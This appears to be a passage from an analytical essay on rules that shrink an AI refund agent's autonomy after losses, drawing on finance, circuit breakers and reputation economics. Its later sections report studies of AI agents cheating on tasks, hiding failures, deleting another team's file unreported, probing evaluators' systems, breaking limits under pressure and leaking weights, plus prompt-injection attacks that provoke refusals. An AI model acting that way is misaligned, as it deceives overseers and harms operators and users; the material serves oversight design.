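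An earlier paper, Hsieh (2023), in *On Data-Driven Drawdown Control with Restart Mechanism in Trading*, offers a way out. When the account gets close to its limit, the investor resets the drawdown to zero and starts again with a smaller exposure. Hsieh tested this on a world share fund from January 2020 to September 2022, with a drawdown limit of 10%:

| Policy | Total return | Largest reported drawdown |
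|---|---|---|
| Hold the fund throughout | 10.6% | 34.2% |
| Cushion rule without restarts | −8.4% | 10.0% |
| Cushion rule with restarts | 21.0% | 10.0% |

The period favors restarts because share prices crashed in early 2020 and then recovered. A restart also weakens the guarantee, since the investor then measures losses from a new, lower peak. An account that falls 9%, restarts and falls another 10% is down 18% from its original peak. If the retailer gives the refund agent a new loss allowance every time the agent uses up the old one, the total loss has no limit.

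The retailer's own rule avoids lock-in through its 30-day window, but it gives autonomy back even if the fault is still there.

### When many actors follow the same rule

A contraction rule that works for one actor can fail when many use it at once. In the 1980s, many large investors bought portfolio insurance, in which they followed a computer model and sold shares or share futures as prices fell. Each investor could cut exposure safely only if others were willing to buy.

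According to *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007), the S&P 500 share index had lost over 9% in a week by the evening of Friday, October 16, 1987, and portfolio insurers had sold less than their models required. Some other institutions expected the remaining sales and sold first. On Monday the index fell about 20%. Portfolio insurers made roughly 40% of that day's futures sales, excluding sales by market makers, the firms that trade continuously to keep a market going.

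Regulators and exchanges disagreed about how much the rule contributed to the crash. The SEC thought it had concentrated and accelerated the selling. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's inquiry found that it contributed significantly but didn't explain the size of the crash, and the acting head of the futures regulator said trading records didn't fit the theory of a downward spiral. Carlson notes that many other institutions were also selling. The crash is therefore good evidence that a shared rule can worsen a fall in prices, but weaker evidence that it can cause one.

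After 1987, exchanges introduced automatic trading halts, which are themselves a shared contraction rule. China's version took effect in January 2016. According to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016), a 5% move in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of more than 7% stopped it for the day. The halts were triggered on two of the first four trading days. Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) reported that the market closed after 13 minutes on 7 January, and the government suspended the rule that night. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) quotes the regulator as saying that the rule's negative effect outweighed its positive one.

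One explanation is that people who expect a halt try to sell before it starts, which makes the halt more likely. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled this "magnet effect" in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. They also found that American share futures became more volatile as the market approached a halt, as the model predicts. Researchers disagree about whether the effect occurred in China. Hui Chen told MIT Sloan that a threshold is likely to backfire if it is too tight for the market's normal volatility. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests basing halts on volatility instead of price, which weakened the effect in its model.

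People might rush to act before an AI agent's autonomy is cut, even if the agent won't because it has no information about its limit. If customers learn that instant refunds stop when the retailer's losses reach $2,000, they have a reason to file their claims sooner.

A chain reaction like the one feared in 1987 would also require one agent's restriction to increase another's losses. Suppose a courier's feed fails and many refund agents lose autonomy at once. Claims pile up, and impatient customers file them again through another channel. A second agent that can't see the pending claims then pays some of them twice and loses its autonomy too. Retailers could reduce this risk by cutting autonomy in small steps and choosing different thresholds, though a looser threshold lets a faulty agent do more harm.

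### Ways to give autonomy back

The simplest way to prevent rapid switching is to restore autonomy at a higher score than the one that triggers a cut. AWS's published design does this, with a five-point gap between the two scores. Microsoft's toolkit reportedly has no such gap, so an agent whose safety rate hovers around 99% could gain and lose permissions repeatedly. Under AgentCap's formula, trust is 0.39 after two anomalies in a row. The agent would then need 20 normal outcomes to regain its permissions if the operator restored them at 0.5, or 111 if the operator restored them at 0.8. The drawback is that an agent that fell below the lower threshold stays restricted until it reaches the higher one, while an equally good agent that never fell below the lower one keeps its permissions.

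A minimum waiting time also stops rapid switching, but the actual wait can be much longer than the minimum. Suppose the retailer required eight weeks without any incident, a stricter version of the Cloud Security Alliance's rule, which counts only critical ones. Every incident would restart the clock, so if the restriction didn't change the incident rate, an agent that averaged one incident a month would wait 23 weeks on average. An agent with twice as many incidents would wait 84 weeks. The rule distinguishes the two agents, but it restricts the acceptable one for more than five months.

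Supervised trial tasks solve the lock-in problem. The restricted agent proposes a decision on each claim, and an employee makes the real one, preferably before seeing the proposal. The retailer gets evidence about the agent without risking money on its decisions. If AgentCap counted such trials, a sandboxed agent with trust of 0.27 could return to 0.8 after 129 normal outcomes.

The drawback is the amount of work. To be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below 1%, the retailer needs about 300 claims without an error, or 25 hours of work for an employee who handles 12 an hour. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass this trial only 22% of the time. A trial of 915 claims that allows up to four errors gives the same confidence, and this agent would pass it about half the time, but it takes 76 hours. Reviewing the claims adds little work if employees have to decide them anyway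 while the agent is restricted.

Restoring autonomy on proof of repair is the fastest option when someone has found the cause. If the agent misread dates and the corrected version handles thousands of old claims properly, a long wait achieves little. But an agent that was only unlucky has nothing to repair, so it would stay restricted forever if proof of repair were the only way back. In the earlier example of a rule that cuts autonomy at three incidents a month, this would happen to the good agents, which were about 70% of those restricted.

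Before restoring the refund agent's autonomy, the retailer should probably require a repair if there is a known fault and a supervised trial if there isn't. Either way, the agent should return at a low daily limit, perhaps $500, and earn increases. The retailer should also decide in advance how many new loss allowances it will grant in a year, so that repeated restarts can't add up to a loss it would never have accepted at once.

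### Simulations and trials of restoration rules

An operator could test much of this choice in simulation. It could create agents with known error rates, give some of them a fault partway through, repair some of those faults and vary how late the audits arrive. It would then compare restoration rules by total harm, how long good agents stay restricted, how often permissions change and how many repaired agents never regain autonomy. For AgentCap, runs of 10,000 calls with anomaly rates between 0.1% and 5% would fill the main gap in the existing test if refusals counted as anomalies, as they do in the real system.

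A simulation can't show how often real repairs fail or how customers respond to a restriction. An operator with many agents could find out by randomly assigning each restricted agent to a fixed wait, a supervised trial or proof of repair, with independent audits of all three groups. If 30% of agents relapsed within 90 days after one method and 20% after another, the operator would need about 290 agents per group to detect the difference reliably. The operator should also record which agents never qualify for restoration, since a rule that restores autonomy to almost no agents will have very few relapses.

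## How developers, operators and agents can game the rule

A start-up that reports every incident can still influence how bad its record looks. Someone has to decide how serious each event was, where one incident ends and the next begins, how many tasks to count when calculating the incident rate, and which agent the record belongs to. Under a contraction rule, all of these decisions affect the start-up's income. The retailer's own staff may also want the record to look better if their department benefits from fast refunds.

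### Incidents that shrink on paper

The severity cutoff alone can change an incident count several-fold. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 reports of AI agents misbehaving, collected from public posts. A language model rated 40.7% of them as negligible, 38.1% as minor, 17.1% as significant and 3.4% as severe. A rule that counted only significant and severe harm would record 739 incidents instead of 3,607. The reports are unverified, so they are poor evidence of how often agents misbehave, but they illustrate how much a developer could gain by rating its own incidents. The retailer can have someone outside both companies re-rate a random sample, including events that the start-up called negligible. That takes staff time, and a small sample will miss occasional abuses.

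The start-up can also change how many incidents there are. If the retailer ignores errors below $500, a $1,200 mistake disappears when the log shows it as three of $400. If the retailer counts incidents whatever their size, the start-up would prefer to record ten wrong refunds from one faulty feed as a single event. In general, if f(x) is the cut that follows a loss of x, splitting a loss pays when

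f(x) + f(y) < f(x + y)

and merging two losses pays when the left side is larger. A cut proportional to the loss removes both temptations. The retailer's formula has this property, since every dollar lost takes $2.50 off the daily limit until nothing is left. But a proportional rule can't be especially harsh on large losses, and it ignores near misses, which cost nothing. An operator that wants either of those things has to group errors by cause before applying the rule, and someone independent has to decide which errors share a cause.

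Error rates have a different weakness, which is that easy tasks can dilute them. In the earlier example, the refund agent made 9.5 errors per 1,000 claims. If it also correctly answers 4,000 questions about where a parcel is for every 1,000 claims, its error rate falls from 0.95% to 0.19%, but the retailer loses as much money as before. Under the betting test described earlier, correct answers to about 690 such questions would offset one wrong refund.

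Giving an agent easy work is legitimate and may be the safest use of a weak agent, but it becomes a problem when the agent uses autonomy earned on easy tasks to do hard ones. The retailer can prevent this by keeping a separate record for each kind of task, or by dividing losses by the money at stake instead of the number of tasks. Each separate record covers fewer tasks, however, so the retailer takes longer to notice that an agent has become worse.

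### Starting again under a new name

A bad record does not deter a developer that can discard it. *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studied this problem on the internet, where people can misbehave and then return under a new identity. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues", meaning that they accept poor treatment from established members until they have built a reputation. This is wasteful because honest newcomers suffer too. But Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation in their model, where many players meet at random, stay for a limited time, can change identity and occasionally make mistakes.

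The refund agent shows why new agents must start with a low limit. After $1,000 of wrong refunds, its daily limit is $2,500. If new agents start at $5,000, the start-up can double the limit by relaunching the same software under another name. The retailer can remove this incentive only by starting new agents at or below the limit for an agent with a bad record. Agents that really are new then start out restricted too, because the retailer can't tell them from relaunched ones.

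*AgentCap* doesn't require new agents to earn permissions through good behavior. Under its example bank policy, a new agent has just enough trust to send money and loses that permission after one anomaly. A copy registered under a new identifier would then have more authority than the original.

*Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of slides on the same problem, covers the alternatives of charging for an identity and getting people to commit to a single identity. The charge must at least equal the benefit of a fresh start. In the earlier contract, three frauds reduced the start-up's promised value from $35,000 to $5,000, so a new identity would have to cost at least $30,000. Many honest start-ups couldn't pay that.

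A permanent identity is more practical for AI agents than for anonymous internet users, because the retailer signs a contract with a company. The retailer can attach the record to that company and to the underlying model, and require disclosure when another firm resells the same product. The start-up can still leave its record behind by moving to a new retailer that has no access to it. Retailers could share records, but they would need common definitions of an incident, and one retailer's mistaken entry could then count against the start-up at all the others.

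### Rare losses that look like good work

Even an accurate, permanent record can favour the more dangerous agent. Suppose a start-up has two versions of an agent. Version A makes one wrong $100 refund a week. Version B avoids these errors by sending each customer's full file to an outside checking service, which creates a 10% chance each year of a leak that costs $100,000.

| | Version A | Version B |
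|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $5,200 | $10,000 |
| Usual daily limit under the retailer's formula | About $3,900 | $5,000 |
| Chance of five years without a loss | Almost zero | 59% |

Version B does nearly twice as much harm on average but has more autonomy. The start-up can end up with B without intending to game the rule. If it tries both versions for six months and keeps the one with the higher limit, it will almost certainly choose B.

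*Optimal Contracts with Hidden Risk* (Li and Williams, 2022) analyses the same problem for an owner who hires a manager. The manager can secretly make a large loss more likely in exchange for a steady income for the firm, much as an insurer takes on risk in exchange for premiums. The income and the losses balance on average, but until a loss occurs, the owner sees only the income and rewards the manager for it.

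The manager avoids the extra risk only if

P ≥ s × F

where F is the size of the large loss, s is how much the manager gains from each extra dollar of ordinary results, and P is what the manager loses when the large loss happens. To see why, suppose the manager raises the yearly chance of the loss by one percentage point. The firm earns an extra 1% of F a year, from which the manager gains 1% of s × F. The manager also faces an extra 1% chance of losing P. The percentages cancel, leaving the condition above.

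The more a contract rewards ordinary results, the harsher the penalty for a large loss has to be. In Li and Williams' main numerical example, a contract designed without considering hidden risk imposed only about half the necessary penalty. In Biais and colleagues' model, the penalty didn't depend on the size of the damage, because the manager couldn't improve ordinary results by taking a larger hidden risk.

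If version B's higher limit brings the start-up $3,000 a year in extra fees, a leak has to cost it at least $30,000. The retailer's formula counts only wrong refunds, so a leak now costs the start-up nothing. Li and Williams suggest a clawback, in which the owner keeps part of the manager's pay in an account and takes some of it after a large loss. The retailer could similarly hold back some of the start-up's fees, but a leak may take ten years to happen, and a small company can't easily wait that long for its income.

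Li and Williams also found that the owner sometimes does better by letting the manager gamble, because preventing it is too expensive. This can happen when the manager has only a small share in the firm's future. In the case of the refund agent, customers would bear much of the harm from a leak, so the retailer has even less reason to pay for prevention. This is another reason for a fixed ban on sending out customer files.

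### With almost nothing left to lose

In December 2007, Matthew Taylor, a trader at Goldman Sachs, had lost most of his profits for the year and faced a much smaller bonus. Li and Williams describe how he placed an $8.3 billion bet on share futures and hid it with false entries. Unwinding the position cost Goldman $118.4 million.

A developer close to losing its contract may have a similar incentive. Suppose the rest of the contract is worth $2,000 to the start-up, and it can rush out an untested update. The update has a one in four chance of fixing the agent and making the contract worth $10,000 more. Otherwise it causes $10,000 of losses. On average that is a loss of $5,000, but the start-up can lose only the $2,000 it has left, so its expected gain is

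0.25 × 10,000 − 0.75 × 2,000 = $1,000

and the retailer bears the rest. If the contract were still worth more than about $3,300, the start-up would do better to test the update first.

Reducing the limit as losses accumulate helps because it caps how much the start-up can gamble. But it doesn't remove the incentive to gamble, which gets stronger as the contract's value approaches zero.

Yet Quebec's drivers became more careful as they approached the limit on penalty points, probably because a driver can't remove points with a risky manoeuvre and has to wait for them to expire. An operator can similarly restore an agent's autonomy after a waiting period or supervised trials, rather than in return for profits. But an agent that has really improved then has to wait, or an employee has to spend hours checking it.

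### What banks did under the Basel formula

Banks provide the best evidence of how companies respond to such a rule. Under the Basel traffic light system, a bank that underestimates its trading risk can immediately hold less capital. The penalty for too many exceptions (days with losses above the estimate) comes later, and the bank may escape it if markets stay calm.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, examined 497 quarterly records from large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada between 2002 and 2013. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. If low estimates were honest mistakes, they should be no more common when a bank is short of capital. The link was stronger at banks with large trading operations, after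 poor stock returns and when the whole financial system was under stress.

Weak banks might simply have had worse models, so Begley and colleagues also compared banks on either side of the line between the green and amber zones. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as those just below. A bank in the green zone has a strong reason to stay there, while one that has just left already faces much of the extra scrutiny. The quality of banks' models is unlikely to change abruptly at the regulator's line, though some of the gap could arise because exceptions tend to cluster.

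Pérignon, Deng and Wang found evidence of the opposite behaviour in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, which showed that banks' estimates were too cautious. Begley and colleagues' figures are consistent with this in calm years. An accurate model should produce 0.63 exceptions a quarter, but the banks averaged 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. They averaged 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

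These findings are compatible if banks estimate risk cautiously when they have plenty of capital and optimistically when they don't. In that case, a regulator can't correct the estimates by multiplying them all by the same number. The retailer would face the same difficulty if it let the start-up estimate the risk of each refund, because the estimates would be least reliable when the start-up was short of money. The retailer could have another company make the estimates, but it would then pay twice for similar work, and that company would understand the agent less well.

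### How often AI agents cheat

An agent can distort its record without planning to protect its autonomy. If it makes an unfinished task look finished, the operator records a success.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan published in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal also describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and finished without filing a report. A rule that relied on such reports would have missed this incident.

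Cheating rates depend heavily on the task. In the cybersecurity tests described in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, every model sometimes tried to cheat. The models didn't reliably admit it when asked, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than others. One model, given a task that a setup error had made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems, setting off a security alert.

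A threatened penalty may make agents behave better. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under stricter instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test system. The strict instructions combined a clearer rule with a threat, so the experiment can't show which helped. An operator could get the benefit of the clearer rule without telling the agent about its autonomy budget.

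Performance targets can push an agent to break its limits. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests whether agents break rules they understand to improve a performance figure, when nobody has told them to. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) varies the pressure on agents doing tasks with explicit limits, such as a budget or a forbidden tool. The retailer creates this kind of conflict if it asks the refund agent to maximise completed claims while the agent's limit is shrinking.

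Cutting an agent's permissions may lead it to use more powerful tools that it still has. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models and found that most sometimes chose a more powerful tool than they needed. They did this more often after a tool had failed. Contraction rules cause failures by refusing requests, so an operator should remove the more powerful alternatives at the same time, though this may also block legitimate work that needs them.

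None of these studies shows a model acting to protect its permissions. The closest is *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), which examines models protecting an assigned goal rather than their autonomy. In one scenario, the harmful action was sending an AI model's confidential weights to an outsider. The tested model almost always refused when the question was a forced choice, but it took the harmful action in all ten samples when it had to act by calling a tool. Asking a model whether it would hide errors to keep its permissions is therefore a poor substitute for observing what it does.

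Operators can make cheating easier to detect by planting opportunities for it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable shortcuts into computer tasks, so that software can identify cheating without a human inspector or an AI judge. The retailer could mix fake claims that offer a tempting shortcut into the agent's normal work. Preparing these claims takes effort, and they reveal only the kinds of cheating that someone thought to include.

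The same technique could test whether agents hide errors to keep their permissions. A developer would give agents tasks in which they are likely to make an error and notice it, tell half of them that each recorded error will reduce their autonomy, and compare how often the two groups disclose errors. A third group, told that only concealed errors will reduce their autonomy, would show whether exempting self-reported errors changes how often agents disclose them.

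### Outsiders who want the agent disabled

A rival retailer, an angry customer or an employee worried about their job might want the refund agent to lose its autonomy. Under the retailer's formula, two false claims of $1,000 each would be enough to cause this, and whoever made them would also keep the money.

A rule that counts blocked actions is easier to trigger, because an outsider's attack doesn't have to succeed. In AgentCap, three refused requests in a row put an agent in the sandbox. AgentCap is designed for cases where an attacker may control documents or messages the agent reads and use them to make it request forbidden actions. With GPT-5.4 on one standard set of attacks, it cut the attacks' success rate from 33% to zero. But each refusal also counts against the agent, so an attack that steals nothing can still put the agent in the sandbox.

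This is a serious drawback of counting machine-logged near misses, which are otherwise useful because developers can't easily hide them. The danger is greater if the fallback is a weaker check than the agent's normal supervision, because the outsider's next attempt would then be more likely to work.

AgentCap's log records the reason for each refusal, so an operator could identify requests that came from untrusted text and block the source instead of restricting the agent. The operator shouldn't ignore those requests altogether, because an agent that often obeys planted instructions is dangerous. A better measure is the share of planted instructions that the agent follows. Sending more of them doesn't by itself raise this share, because it adds attempts as well as failures. To calculate this share, the operator would also have to detect the attempts that the agent resisted, which is harder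 because they may leave no refused request in the log.

AgentCap's tests measure whether an attacker can make the agent do harm, but not how much legitimate work an attacker can block by provoking refusals. Its developers could measure this with the same tasks by planting instructions meant only to trigger refusals and counting how many legitimate requests then fail.
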